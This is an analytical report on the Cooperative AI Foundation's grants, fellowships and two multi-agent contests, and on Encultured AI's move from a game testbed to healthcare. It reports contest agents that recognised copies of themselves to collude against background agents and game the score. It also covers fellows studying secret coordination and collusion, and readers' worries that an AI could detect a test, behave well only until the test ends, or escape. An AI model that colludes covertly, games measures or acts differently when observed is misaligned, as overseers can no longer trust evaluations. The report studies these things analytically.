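The Cooperative AI Foundation funded only three of the about 350 proposals it received in 2024, although the awards used less than half of that year's grant budget. In *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* (2024), Tilli wrote that a large majority of the proposals were outside the programme's scope, and that many of the rest did not fit its priorities. The Foundation had deliberately kept the scope broad, and Tilli called the result a failure of communication by the Foundation.

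The Foundation had not accepted a single proposal without conditions or revisions. It also sent detailed comments to many of the applicants it rejected. Unfortunately, as a result, some people with hopeless proposals took any comment as encouragement and applied again, while several with promising ideas never reapplied.

The process also took a lot of expert time. Staff passed doubtful proposals on to the next stage to be safe, and the Foundation had to hire contractors to help with the first reviews. Senior outside researchers, most of them unpaid, then sat on the committee that made the recommendations. They were not always available, and because the members changed from round to round, nobody learned much from earlier decisions. From the third round, the committee also checked the first reviewers' selections, which added about a week.

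The Foundation changed most of this for 2025:

- Applicants had to choose from a list of specific research areas. Two had high priority: the abilities that matter for cooperation, and the tendencies of AI systems to use them.
- Everyone sent a short proposal first, and only the best applicants wrote a full one. They then received comments while they could still revise it.
- An early-career track offered up to £100,000 for a project of up to a year, mainly by one person.
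- Foundation staff made the recommendations to trustees, with outside experts as advisers.
- The number of rounds fell from four a year to two.

The Foundation also decided to reject more proposals early, at the risk of losing some good ones, even though it could not find enough to fund. Tilli argued that quicker decisions would save about 40% of the effort in the early stages, lose very few good proposals, and let reviewers spend the time improving the best ones. This is reasonable if strong proposals are easy to recognize, but less so if the best ideas come from people in other fields who don't yet know how to describe their work in the Foundation's terms.

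Early evidence suggests that the redesign led to more grants, but the total awarded may not have risen. By late July 2025 the Foundation had published three grants that began that year, to Taylor, Hatz and the Stockholm institute, and said that it had made four more. That makes seven grants in under seven months, compared with three in all of 2024. The three published grants total roughly £150,000, less than the average single grant in 2024 (£219,000). The Foundation did not publish the sizes of the other four, and its announcement did not include the number of applicants, so it is unclear whether the success rate improved or whether the Foundation spent more of its budget.

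The Foundation gave the first award on its early-career track to Hatz, an associate professor, although it had described the track as being for postdoctoral and similar applicants. Taylor's grant went to the Center on Long-Term Risk, which the Foundation's main donor also funds directly. Both choices suggest that the Foundation was still finding many of its candidates among people and groups it already had ties to, though neither is evidence of low standards.

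In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners opened a joint fund of up to $10 million for research on large populations of interacting agents. It offers grants of up to $300,000 or up to $1 million, with awards due in autumn 2026. The Foundation could not find enough good proposals to spend £1.57 million (about $2 million) in 2024, so it will need many more now. The new fund's narrower subject, better-known backers and larger grants should help.

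### The doctoral fellowship

The Foundation launched its fellowship for PhD students in autumn 2024. *Apply to the Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship by October 14th*, a notice on the EA Forum, offered up to $40,000 a year plus tuition fees. The Foundation chose sixteen fellows and fully funded eight of them. The other eight became affiliates, who received only some of the benefits. About 30% of the applications were relevant and of high quality, according to the 2024 accounts. This was a much higher proportion than in the grant programme that year, perhaps because students ask for less money and have years to develop a project.

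The accounts report 150 applicants, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2025) reports 177. The Foundation later described 240 applications for the second round as a 35% rise, which fits 177 but not 150. The lower figure may be an early or partial count. Either way, about one applicant in ten got a place.

The second round was harder to get into. The Foundation chose fourteen fellows from 240 applicants, or about 6% (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, 2026). Scholars, the fellows with extra money for living costs, "ranked among the top 1% of applicants". That would be two or three people, so the number of students with substantial funding probably fell sharply from eight in the first round. Scholars could still receive up to $40,000 a year for up to three years, but the Foundation counted any existing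 stipend toward that limit, so a student with a $25,000 stipend could receive at most $15,000 more.

The third round of the Cooperative AI Foundation's fellowship, *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, offers each fellow $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, small equipment grants, and paid travel to some events. No fellow in this round will receive a tuition or living stipend. Each fellowship lasts a year, and fellows can apply to extend it. Applications close on 20 December 2026.

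The Foundation announced the change without giving a reason. It may have wanted to support more people, since the $40,000 that a scholar could receive in a year would cover the yearly budgets of five fellows under the new terms. It may also have been cautious about money, because the donor's four-year commitment appears to end in 2025 or 2026, and a three-year stipend from 2027 would commit the Foundation to payments until the end of the decade. Both explanations are guesses. The fellowship used to pay for a doctorate but now supplements the income of students who already have other funding, so it will do less for people who could not otherwise afford to work on the subject.

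It is too early to judge the fellows' research, but their backgrounds show how small the field still is. Nine of the thirty fellows in the first two rounds had a supervisor who also held one of the Foundation's research grants, and one of the first sixteen, Chandler Smith, was a research engineer at the Foundation. Few professors work on cooperation between AI systems, so good students gather around them. This overlap makes it easy to count the same paper twice, once for the professor's grant and once for the student's fellowship. The second round took up some newer problems. One fellow will look inside AI models for the mechanisms that let agents coordinate in secret, and another plans to plant decoy agents among AI researchers' automated assistants to see whether the assistants can be drawn into collusion.

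## What the Foundation's two contests found

The Cooperative AI Foundation has also run two public contests with Google DeepMind and university researchers, at NeurIPS in 2023 and 2024. Entrants built AI agents for mixed-motive games, and the organizers tested the agents with unfamiliar partners. In the first contest, which ran in a testbed called Melting Pot, most teams trained their agents by reinforcement learning. In the second, which ran in a testbed called Concordia, they used a language model. Of the Foundation's projects, the contests are the closest to controlled experiments, because all the final entries faced the same tests.

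### How Melting Pot scores an agent

Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, describe the four games that the organizers chose:

- Clean Up: seven players eat apples, which grow only if somebody cleans the river.
- Allelopathic Harvest: sixteen players have different favourite colours of berry, but berries ripen faster when one colour dominates.
- Territory: nine players claim walls and can break into each other's rooms or knock each other out of the game.
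- Prisoner's Dilemma Arena: eight players collect tokens that stand for cooperation or defection, then seek out another player to interact with.

Each test mixes a team's agents with background agents, which the organizers had trained to behave in particular ways. One kind cleans the river only when others are cleaning it. In some tests the team's agents are the majority and have to keep cooperation going when background agents join, while in others they are the minority and have to adapt to how the background agents behave. The agents see the game as an image and cannot talk.

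A team's score was the average reward of its own agents, not counting what the background agents earned. The organizers rescaled the scores so that 1.0 matched their best baseline method, then averaged them over the tests and games.

The florists' game shows how such a score can mislead. Adding 3 to each payoff gives two cooperators (low bidders) 2 points each and two defectors 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. These are not the contest's payoffs, but the three partners in this example resemble background agents in the contest. One always cooperates, one always defects, and the unforgiving one cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the game. Each entrant plays ten rounds with each partner. The conditional entrant starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move.

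| Entrant | With the cooperator | With the defector | With the unforgiving partner | Entrant's average | Partners' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 30 | 10 | 12 | 17.3 | 6.3 |
| Always generous | 20 | 0 | 20 | 13.3 | 23.3 |
| Conditional | 20 | 9 | 20 | 16.3 | 17.3 |

The selfish agent wins, although its partners earn about a third of what the conditional agent's partners earn. Its lead comes from the partner that never retaliates. If the test included a second unforgiving partner, the conditional agent would come first with 17.3, ahead of the selfish agent on 16 and the generous one on 15. The ranking therefore depends partly on which partners the organizers chose.

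A team can game a test in another way when its agents are the majority. Suppose that half of every entrant's games are against copies of itself, and the other half are against the three partners in the table. The selfish agent now averages 13.7, the generous one 16.7 and the conditional one 18.2. A fourth agent, which cooperates with its copies and defects against everyone else, averages 18.7 and wins, provided it can recognize its copies.

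### The 2023 contest

The Melting Pot contest attracted more than 600 participants in over 100 teams. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page for 2023 lists $10,000 in prizes, up to $50,000 in computing credits and $10,000 in travel grants. Of the 73 teams that submitted agents during development, 23 went on to the final evaluation, which had 51 unseen tests. Eight of those 23 teams beat the best baseline.

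The winners, a team called Marlshmallows, wrote rules for each game by hand instead of training their agents, then watched how the rules performed and adjusted them. Their rules for Territory included a way for agents to recognize copies of themselves. At the start, each agent turns and fires its claiming beam in a fixed sequence and treats any neighbour that does not do the same as a stranger.

Other teams had the same idea. Two that used reinforcement learning wrote that the ideal strategy in the prisoner's dilemma was to cooperate with their own agents and defect against the background agents. One of them could not make this work in time and trained its agents simply to cooperate. A third team, Tess-v1, trained its Territory agents with a reward of 0.75 for capturing a wall and 1 for killing another player.

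Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the background agents badly off, and that the problem was worst when the teams' agents followed hand-written rules. In one Territory game, two agents from the same team killed the only background agent and then shared the territory. In a Clean Up game, a team's agents lined up to identify each other, got a background agent to start cleaning the river, and then ate apples while it worked. Dafoe and colleagues had warned in 2020 that a group that cooperates well can shut others out, and entrants built such groups to win the contest.

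Averaging scores caused a second problem. The top two teams did extremely well in a few games and very badly in others. For example, an entry with scores of 2.4, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 averages 1.1, so it beats one that scores 1.05 in every game. The organizers concluded that they should have ranked the teams game by game and used several measures of social welfare, including the effect on background agents.

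Their second suggestion is sensible but hard to turn into a single score. If the entrants in the table above were ranked by their own points plus their partners', the conditional agent would beat the selfish one by 33.7 to 23.7. The always-generous agent would beat both with 36.7, because it gives 30 points to the partner that always defects. This ranking would reward being exploited, although the organizers wanted agents that antisocial players could not easily exploit.

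The contest therefore gives only limited support to the claim that trained agents can learn to cooperate with strangers. Several reinforcement-learning entries did beat the baseline with unfamiliar partners, and the differences between the leading teams were larger than chance would explain. But the games were familiar, and the organizers suspected that the final tests were more like the public ones than they had intended. The best entry worked because people could understand the games and write down what the agent should do. The contest gives stronger evidence that measures of cooperation can mislead. One plausible score rewarded agents that attacked outsiders, which the organizers discovered only by watching videos and checking what the other players had earned.

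### How Concordia scores an agent

In Concordia the games consist entirely of text. A language model called the game master runs each one, like the person who runs a tabletop role-playing game. A turn goes roughly as follows:

1. The game master gives the agent a written description of what it can observe.
2. The entrant's code turns this description, and the agent's memories, into questions for a second language model. It might ask what the other players want, for instance.
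3. The agent writes what it will try to do.
4. The game master decides what actually happens and tells the players.

A model then scores each player on the outcome. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five settings: contestants on a reality show play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma, friends choose which pub to visit, merchants haggle over fruit, workers decide whether to strike, and two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders. For the final evaluation, the organizers made 14 unseen versions of these settings, with different times, places and numbers of players. Each agent also received a life story that its designers could not see beforehand.

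All the Concordia entries ran on Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, and teams wrote only the code around it. The organizers limited how often an agent could call the model. Differences between entries therefore came from their code or from luck. This makes Concordia the better controlled of the two contests, since Melting Pot teams could train their agents however they liked.

One of the published examples is a fruit seller called Maeve, whose agent came thirteenth. Maeve tells a buyer that she paid two coins for each of her bruised apples, offers them at one and a half, and then suggests one and a quarter. Unless she was bluffing about the two coins, she would lose three-quarters of a coin on each apple at that last price. The organizers had another language model summarize the agents' behaviour, and its summary praised Maeve's flexibility and pragmatism. Such summaries are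 useful for finding interesting cases, but they are poor evidence that an agent bargained well.

### The 2024 results

In the first stage of the final, all 25 entries played with background agents designed by the organizers, who ranked the entries by Elo, a chess rating system based on who beats whom. In the second stage, the five best entries played with each other and with the organizers' baseline, the "rational agent".

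| Agent | First stage | Final | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 4th | 1st | Looks for common ground while keeping its own expected profit in mind |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 2nd | 2nd | Builds a picture of the world and the other agents, then prompts the model to act as a trusted adviser |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | 5th | 3rd | Gives each action a loss score from 0 to 10 and picks the smallest expected loss |
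| super_agent | 3rd | 4th | Considers the other players' states of mind and avoids risk |
| rational_agent | 16th | 5th | The organizers' baseline |
| Megamind | 1st | 6th | Chooses one of several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents |

Megamind ranked first with partners that the organizers had designed, but last, below the baseline, with strong agents from other teams. This drop is the most direct evidence from either contest about how agents perform with new partners. It could easily be a fluke, since it comes from one final with six agents, and three other ranking methods put Megamind fourth rather than sixth. Still, it is what one would expect if skill with one group of partners does not carry over well to another.

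Recognizing copies did not help this time. An entry called Secret AIgent, which could detect clones of itself, came twentieth, and another called Sherlock, which looked for potential colluders among the other players, came twenty-third. Both finished behind the baseline.

The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best), though agents came close to 0.9 in one test. The organizers had labelled each setting beforehand with the abilities it seemed to require. Agents scored 10 to 20 points lower (out of 100) where they had to persuade, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was the main ability that separated the best agents from the baseline. This is a slight problem for a field that hopes to advance cooperation faster than manipulation, because a persuasive agent may be good at both.

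The contest's best-known result is that 15 entries beat the best baseline, the rational agent. The full ranking shows that these were 15 of the 25 final entries, each from a different team. The Cooperative AI Foundation's trustees reported the result alongside totals of 197 people and 878 submissions, so it is easy to misread as 15 of the people (8%) or 15 of the submissions (2%). The other submissions were mostly earlier attempts during development.

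Fifteen finalists (60%) beat the baseline, but many did so by very little. The lowest-rated of the fifteen had an Elo rating of 1480, against 1477 for the baseline rational agent. On the usual Elo scale, a 3-point lead means winning 50.4% of the time, and even Megamind's first-stage lead of 111 points means winning only about 65% of the time. In a separate statistical analysis, Smith and colleagues found that only five agents were significantly better than the baseline.

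Several participants told the organizers that their agents had done much better in development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues accept that this may reflect overfitting, with teams tuning their agents too closely to the practice tests, rather than a limit on what language models can do. Gemma 2 also caused some agents to lose track of their goals, or to say one thing and do another. A contest with one small model from 2024 cannot show how well a current model would cooperate.

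The scores from both contests are also weak evidence of how agents would behave in actual use. No people took part in the games, no money changed hands, and no agent had an owner who could step in. A florist's advertising agent would meet agents from many companies, some of them tuned for profit rather than for a cooperation prize. A high score also doesn't show that an agent cooperates with the right people. In the strike setting, workers succeed by acting together against their boss. An agent that is good at this might be equally good at helping two florists rig their bids.

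### Contests that reward spite

Caspar Oesterheld of Carnegie Mellon University described another problem in July 2026, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. Most contests reward an entrant's rank, not its points, so an entrant can gain by hurting a rival. Suppose Ada's agent has 100 points, Bo's has 102, and Ada's can give up 1 point to make Bo's lose 5. Ada's agent shouldn't do this if only its own points matter, but in a contest it should, because it would then win 99 to 97.

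Oesterheld's remedy divides the entrants at random into two groups. Each agent plays only against agents in the other group, and the organizers rank it only against agents in its own, so it gains nothing by hurting an opponent.

Splitting the entrants into two groups makes the ranking less reliable, because each agent meets fewer opponents. With 40 entrants, an agent would normally play 39 others, but after an even split it would play 20. (The post gives 19, apparently by mistake.) Outsiders could also bring the incentive back by publishing a combined ranking of both groups. Organizers can make this harder by releasing fewer scores, but then nobody can tell how close the runner-up came.

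Oesterheld guesses that spite matters little in simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments, where entrants have few ways to hurt an opponent without losing much themselves. Spite also matters less when there are many entrants, because a random opponent is unlikely to be a close rival, whereas with only two, any loss to one is a gain to the other.

By this reasoning, the Melting Pot contest gave entrants no reason for spite, since the teams' agents never met each other. The agents attacked background agents because doing so raised their own scores. Splitting the teams into groups would have changed nothing, but measuring what happened to the background agents might have helped.

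The Concordia final is a better candidate for Oesterheld's remedy. Six agents played each other and the organizers ranked them against each other, so one agent's loss could help the other five. Nothing in the published results shows that a finalist acted out of spite. But one team in the contest said that its agent manipulated opponents' reasoning in a "zero-sum competitive environment", although the organizers had designed the games so that players could gain together. Splitting the finalists into two groups of three would have removed the incentive to hurt opponents, but each agent would have faced three opponents instead of five, which is a very small sample. Letting more entries into the final might be simpler.

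The Foundation is also funding research by the Center on Long-Term Risk, through a grant, on how AI agents acquire spiteful goals in training.

### Whether the contests built a community

In March 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* stated that the main goal had been to build a community of researchers interested in cooperation between language models. Better agents and a report on their designs were secondary. Both contests also aimed for agreement on how to measure cooperation.

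Turnout was respectable. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Suárez, Choe and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 200 participants and submissions for another multi-agent contest at the same conference as Melting Pot. Concordia attracted about as many people as Neural MMO, and Melting Pot about three times as many. But signing up takes little commitment, and many participants in both contests did not get far.

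The 2024 contest seems to have reached people whom the Foundation's grants did not. The top three entrants each worked alone: Taehun Cha, a doctoral student at Korea University; Avinaash Anand Kulandaivel, who had no institutional affiliation; and Hyeonggeun Yun, from a company. Other entrants came from a Colombian bank and the Communication University of China. Some teams formed in the contest's online chat group or at a hackathon that the Foundation and Apart Research ran beforehand.

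The contest was also cheap. Contestants received $33,000 in computing support, with help from DeepMind, and $10,000 in prizes. The total is about 15% of the average research grant the Foundation awarded in 2024, though it excludes travel grants and the organizers' time.

A community also needs people to stay. All nine organizers listed for 2023 returned in 2024, eight as organizers and one as an adviser. It is less clear how many contestants returned. The Melting Pot report lists nine contestants as authors, and none of them is among the nearly seventy people credited in the Concordia report. This is weak evidence that few contestants returned. If one in ten of the Melting Pot contestants had come back and earned a credit, there would still be a 39% chance that none of those nine was among them. The change from reinforcement learning to language models also gave people a good reason to drop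 out.

At least one Concordia contestant, Emanuel Tewolde, did have a longer connection with the field. He is almost certainly the doctoral student from Conitzer's laboratory who became one of the Foundation's first fellows. But he was already working on cooperative AI, so the contest did not bring him into the field.

Both contests produced the reports the organizers had promised, and the Concordia scenarios and code are public. The second contest built on the first, keeping Melting Pot's division between games and background agents and its tests with the entrant in the majority or the minority. It only partly followed the organizers' 2023 advice. Its Elo ratings prevent one very large score from deciding the result, but they are still based on how well each agent did for itself.

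The contests have not produced agreement on how to measure cooperation. Smith and colleagues ranked the entries in the first stage of the Concordia final in five ways, and the eventual winner placed anywhere from second to thirteenth depending on the method.

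## Encultured AI's public statements, from a video game to healthcare

Encultured AI planned to build an online video game in which ordinary players would share a world with experimental AI agents. The game would serve as a testbed with human participants, which neither of the Cooperative AI Foundation's contests had. Andrew Critch, co-author of the 2020 agenda ARCHES, and Nick Hay set out the plan in three posts in August 2022. Protocol Labs' *Encultured AI*, an entry on a job board, lists the company as founded in 2021 and located in Oakland, California.

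By the autumn of 2024 the company was helping patients prepare for doctor's appointments. Almost everything known about this change comes from the founders, who do not appear to have published an account of what happened to the game.

### The benchmarks Critch and Hay wanted

In its first post, *Enabling New Benchmarks*, Encultured AI sorted safety topics by how much attention they got from AI researchers thinking about threats to humanity's survival. Four were already popular: truthfulness, learning what people want, understanding what goes on inside AI systems, and reliability in unfamiliar situations. Cooperative AI was still emerging, as were ways for people with different values to share control of one system. Critch and Hay's definition of cooperative AI included preventing harmful collusion between AI systems, so one of their benchmarks might have failed the two florists' agents for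 rigging bids.

Critch and Hay wrote most about two topics that they thought safety researchers had missed. One was "life-aligned helpers", AI systems that look after living things. Unlike the abstract players of game theory, living things have soft bodies, health that can fail at any scale from a cell to a community, and boundaries such as skin, homes, borders and taboo subjects. Researchers had often tried to make AI agents safer by telling them to minimize side effects. Critch and Hay thought that telling them to respect boundaries would often be more precise. A household robot that minimizes side effects might hesitate to move a chair, while one that respects boundaries could rearrange the kitchen its owner asked it to tidy but would not enter the flat next door.

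They drew on biology for evidence that such principles carry over between species and scales. The biologist Michael Levin had shown that opening and closing the channels between cells can make genetically cancerous cells behave normally, and healthy cells form tumours, without changing their genes. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp had traced many emotions to brain structures that mammals share, and Hay had co-written a 2016 paper arguing that AI designers should use Panksepp's findings. This evidence is suggestive, but a cell's channels are very different from a country's borders. An agent that respects one kind of boundary might well ignore another, and a good benchmark could have tested whether it did.

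The other neglected topic was culture. People learn much of what they value from those around them, and Critch and Hay wanted to test AI systems in simulations of simple human-like cultures as well as in groups of independent agents. They also worried that an AI system could change a culture by taking part in it. To support this work, they decided to start with a physics engine, the software that determines how things move and collide in a virtual world.

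### Why they chose a video game

Many of these tests would be more useful with people in them. Critch and Hay first thought of paying participants, then wondered whether they could offer a service that people would want anyway. In *Providing a Service*, Encultured AI compared six possibilities:

| Service | Can grow safely? | Training data | Geopolitical effect | Tests of physical assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
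| Video games | Yes | Good | Can be stabilizing | Possible in simulation |
| Healthcare | Yes | Hard to get | Stabilizing | Possible |
| Agriculture | Possibly | Poor | Stabilizing | Possible |
| Social media | Possibly | Good | Not very stabilizing | Not possible |
| Therapy | Possibly | Hard to get | Unclear | Not possible |
| Education | With more difficulty | Good | Not very stabilizing | Not possible |

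A service can "grow safely" if the company can follow market incentives and still serve its original purpose. Education did badly here because parents and governments pay for it while children and students use it. The geopolitical column is about whether a powerful country would be alarmed by a rival's progress. Few governments worry about a rival getting better at farming, but a government might see a rival's tutoring software as a propaganda tool. The last column is about helping people with bodies, which ruled out social media, tutoring and therapy.

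Critch and Hay ruled out agriculture because they saw no good way to involve many users. Healthcare "came close to being our top choice". In the comparison table, it equals or beats video games in every column except training data, which privacy law made difficult to obtain. The choice of a game therefore depended on the need for data about people.

Some of the ratings for games were generous. One reader replied that game companies have an incentive to make their products as addictive as possible. Critch and Hay had argued that players pay only for what they find fun, but people also pay for things they wish they could stop doing. If that objection is right, games should be rated "possibly" in the first column, and the case for healthcare looks even stronger.

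### How the game was to serve researchers

The third post, *Building a Video Game*, announced the choice. Encultured AI wanted to create a game world where many people could have fun in different ways. Researchers inside and outside the company would be able to use the underlying platform to run experiments with the players' knowledge. If an experimental agent spoiled the game, either by wrecking things or by changing the players' culture in ways they disliked, its makers would have a reason not to let it act alone in the real world. The company hoped to eventually challenge leading laboratories to make their AI play "in a way that humans end up endorsing".

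Critch and Hay did not specify how they would measure whether humans endorse an agent, and the result could depend on whom the researchers ask. Suppose that Ada and Bo run rival flower stalls in the game, and a laboratory's agent persuades them both to stop undercutting each other. Ada and Bo are delighted, but the players who buy their flowers pay more. Averaging all the players' ratings would not solve this problem. If 950 players enjoy the game one point more on a ten-point scale and 50 enjoy it eight points less, average enjoyment still rises by 0.55 points. The Melting Pot organizers met a similar problem in 2023, when agents with high scores turned out to have left others badly off.

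Critch and Hay said much more about the game's principles than about what players would do in it. The game would reward cooperation more than other games do, and if players demanded violence, it would also reward them for finding ways to avoid it. No character would be capable of conscious suffering. The company would watch for agents that could improve themselves and escape onto the internet, though it thought this extremely unlikely with the technology of 2022. It would also keep the game open to experiments however the product developed.

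### Objections from readers in 2022

Several readers doubted that the company could win players while also serving research. The founders had argued in the announcement that the two goals were compatible, because a larger and happier population of players would make a better place to test AI. One commenter added that testing whether AI behaves well might itself lead to what players want. This reasoning holds for agents that players enjoy meeting, but safety tests are partly meant to find agents they don't, and each one found would have spoiled the game for some customers.

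Others thought the project would fail as a game. One reader, who had been on several failed amateur teams, asked what players would do and why it would be fun, and noticed that the company was not advertising for a game designer. The reader estimated about an 80% chance that the founders would be shocked by the difficulty and give up within a year, and advised them to build AI for existing studios instead. The company did have an experienced developer, Brandon Reinhart, who had worked on *Unreal Tournament* at Epic Games and then spent twelve years at Valve, where he worked on *Team Fortress 2* and *Dota 2*. The reader had missed this and conceded the point, but still could not tell what the game was about.

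Readers of the EA Forum copy of Encultured AI's announcement also suggested starting smaller. One asked why the company did not put its agents into a popular game that users can modify, such as *Minecraft*. Another proposed a text-based game, which would be cheaper to build and easier to connect to language models. This was good advice in hindsight, since within about two years the Foundation and its partners were running the text-based Concordia contest, though without the human players that Encultured most wanted.

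On the danger of speeding up AI, one reader guessed that the games industry contributed mainly by getting consumers to pay for better hardware, and suggested a plain visual style that would run on cheap computers. Another warned that an agent able to plan and bargain with people could become dangerous quickly and would need constant supervision. The founders' promise to guard against self-improving agents partly addresses the second concern. It doesn't address hardware, but one game would have made little difference to the chip market.

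The most serious doubt was whether good behaviour in a game would predict good behaviour elsewhere. A reader argued that once an AI system works out that it is in a game, there is little reason to expect it to behave the same way in other settings. With members of the public playing and nobody keeping the tests secret, any system of human ability would work it out. Limiting the game to a few expert players under tighter control would make the secret easier to keep but would produce too little data.

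The announcement's main claim was that an agent that behaves badly in the game probably should not run on its own outside it. This remains reasonable even if the agent knows it is playing. The objection is more serious for the proposed challenge to laboratories, which treats good behaviour as a sign of safety. A system that recognizes the test can behave well until the test ends and then stop, so good behaviour in the game would not have been enough to approve an agent.

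Critch and Hay wrote that their company alone would not make the difference between a good and a bad future, and asked readers not to judge it by that standard. One reader of the first post gave the company a 90% chance of failing, "but potentially usefully". The reader's main reasons were that AI systems might learn to deceive and seek power, and that a system more capable than people might not care about their culture. The game has apparently not been released, but this doesn't show that those reasons were right, because no published experiment got far enough to test them.

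### The move to healthcare

The company announced the change on its blog. About two years after the company's original announcement in August 2022, a reader noticed the change and asked Critch for a postmortem on the game. By 12 October 2024, Critch had written about his reasons for working in healthcare. The change therefore became public within about two years of August 2022, most likely in the second year. Directories are little help in narrowing down the date, since LessWrong's page on the company still listed the testbed as its main strategy at the end of December 2024.

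According to the company's announcement, its immediate goal as a gaming-oriented business had been to research how people and AI interact, which would eventually bring benefits well beyond entertainment. It had since come to see healthcare as a likely next step after gaming. This account has some support, since healthcare had been a close second in 2022 and the company's website had described video games as its starting point. But there is no sign that the company finished the game, as "next step" would normally imply. The 2022 posts had also described a platform that more and more researchers would use over the following decade, which is hard to reconcile with a brief first stage.

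Critch gave a fuller explanation in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024). He put the chance that humanity would not survive the development of AI at about 85%. He attributed 35 points of this to losing control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. He attributed the other 50 to a slower process after AGI, in which people hand over one industry after another until the economy no longer needs them or provides for them. He thought this could happen even if the AI systems always obeyed their owners. Some owners would care more about their own goals than about humanity's survival, and some would welcome machines as humanity's successors. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he guessed that 1% to 10% of AI developers were comfortable with that outcome.

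The same worry motivated ARCHES, but Critch now proposes a commercial remedy. Mining, construction, manufacturing and freight can serve machines, whereas healthcare, farming, education and entertainment mostly serve people. He argued that if businesses that look after people do well, they will have the money and motive to lobby for rules that keep people alive and in charge. He thought activists and charities had neglected this approach and that more of them should start companies.

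One reader asked how people could keep such rules in place without the economic, political or military power to enforce them. Critch replied that people had to keep some of that power to survive at all, and that as customers, they still had some in healthcare. His reply explains why he wants to protect the industry but not how a start-up could do it. Another reader suspected that automated industries would take so many resources that little would be left for healthcare, even if nobody automated healthcare itself. Critch's case does not depend entirely on resolving these questions, because he wrote that he would find it rewarding to help people with their health even if humanity did not survive.

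### What the company released and who works there

No public release of the game, the physics engine or any benchmark has come to light. LessWrong's page lists only the three posts and an appendix to one of them, all from 2022. The reader who asked for a postmortem also wondered whether another team could take over the company's designs and prototypes, but it is not clear that any prototypes existed. Encultured may have done work that it kept private, and it had no duty to publish.

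A reader who found the healthcare business's website vague asked Critch what it did for a patient. Critch said that patients can hire HealthcareAgents to gather their medical records in one place, research a health question and suggest good questions for an appointment. The staff build and use AI tools as they work, but do not train AI on sensitive patient data, and patients can have their data deleted afterwards. Critch compared the service to Picnic Health, which matches patients with clinical trials, but said that HealthcareAgents did more general research and advocacy.

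BayesMed is another name for Encultured's healthcare work, not clearly a second product. Encultured AI's *Client waitlist form for patients & clinicians interested in AI-assisted healthcare* lists BayesMed and HealthcareAgents among the service names the company was testing in advertisements, along with the less common CureWith, HealthyWith, HealWith and MedThrough. The form offers support to patients and clinicians, mostly in the United States. Advertising under half a dozen names suggests that the company was still looking for its customers, but the form is undated and the search may be over.

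TheMultiplicity.ai may be a later project by the same people, but its public description does not name Encultured, Critch or Hay. It sends one question to several companies' language models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini, and shows where their answers agree and differ. It also offers rankings and numerical estimates. Even if the service belongs to Encultured, it differs from the 2022 testbed because it compares separate answers and does not test how AI systems behave towards each other.

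According to SCAI's *Andrew CRITCH* (2023), a profile on a Singapore government website, Critch was chief executive in December 2023 and spent most of his time at the company while working part-time at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. In 2024 he said he spent one to one and a half days a week on controlling AI, including his work at Berkeley and as a volunteer for a grantmaking fund. He named Hay and Jaan Tallinn, an investor who helped build Skype, as his co-founders in the healthcare business. Critch and Hay alone wrote the 2022 posts. It is unclear whether Reinhart stayed or how many people the company employs.

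The only figure for Encultured's funding comes from a directory entry, VCBacked's *Encultured AI* (2023), which lists $4.1 million in total. It lists the latest round, in March 2023, as a Series A, usually the first large round after seed funding. Encultured has not confirmed these details in its posts about the game or in Critch's essay. VCBacked still described Encultured as a video game company in June 2026, so the total may leave out anything raised for healthcare.

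### Possible reasons for the change

The best-documented explanation for the move to healthcare is the founders' priorities, although the founders wrote the documents themselves. Critch said he had worked on one problem, the danger from many AI systems under different control, first through open-source game theory (the study of games between programs that can read each other's code), then through video games with caretaking relationships, and now through healthcare. His 2022 and 2024 arguments overlap a good deal. "Multi-scale health" was a topic for benchmarks in the 2022 post, and in 2024 he again wrote about health in cells, families and countries. In its announcement, the company looked forward to AI that could one day repair damage in cells and organs, and perhaps in groups of people. It speculated that the theory needed to treat an autoimmune disease might not be so different from the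 theory needed to heal a social conflict.

Critch does not explain in his essay why he gave up on games. He lists entertainment among the industries that serve people, so a successful game would have counted towards his goal. The only relevant difference he mentions between games and healthcare is geopolitical. In 2022 he and Hay wrote that progress in games could be stabilizing, but by 2024 he thought the United States or China might see the other's progress in entertainment as a propaganda threat. That is a reason to prefer healthcare, but it seems too minor to have ended two years of work on its own.

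Critch did not say that language models had made the game obsolete, though outsiders might explain the move to healthcare that way. He and Hay announced the game about three months before ChatGPT came out, and planned to begin with a physics engine. By 2024, researchers could test cooperation in plain text, and a small company could use a language model to read medical records. But language models could equally have made the game easier to build, as the reader who proposed a text-based version expected. Critch did write that ChatGPT's release had done far more to make policymakers take AGI seriously than all the arguments and reports before it, and he used this to support his case for building products.

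His forecasts may also have contributed. In 2024 he thought AGI was 80% likely before the end of 2029, which would leave a testbed planned for the next decade little time to be useful. But he also wrote that he preferred to work on problems at least five years away, because others were already working on nearer ones.

Encultured may have been short of money, though no founder has said so. If VCBacked's figure is right, the company could have paid a team of ten, at $200,000 per person a year, until about the spring of 2025. An online game for large numbers of players could easily have needed more money than that, so the founders may have realized they could not finish it. Tallinn's involvement might have eased the problem, but there is no public record of whether he invested or how much.

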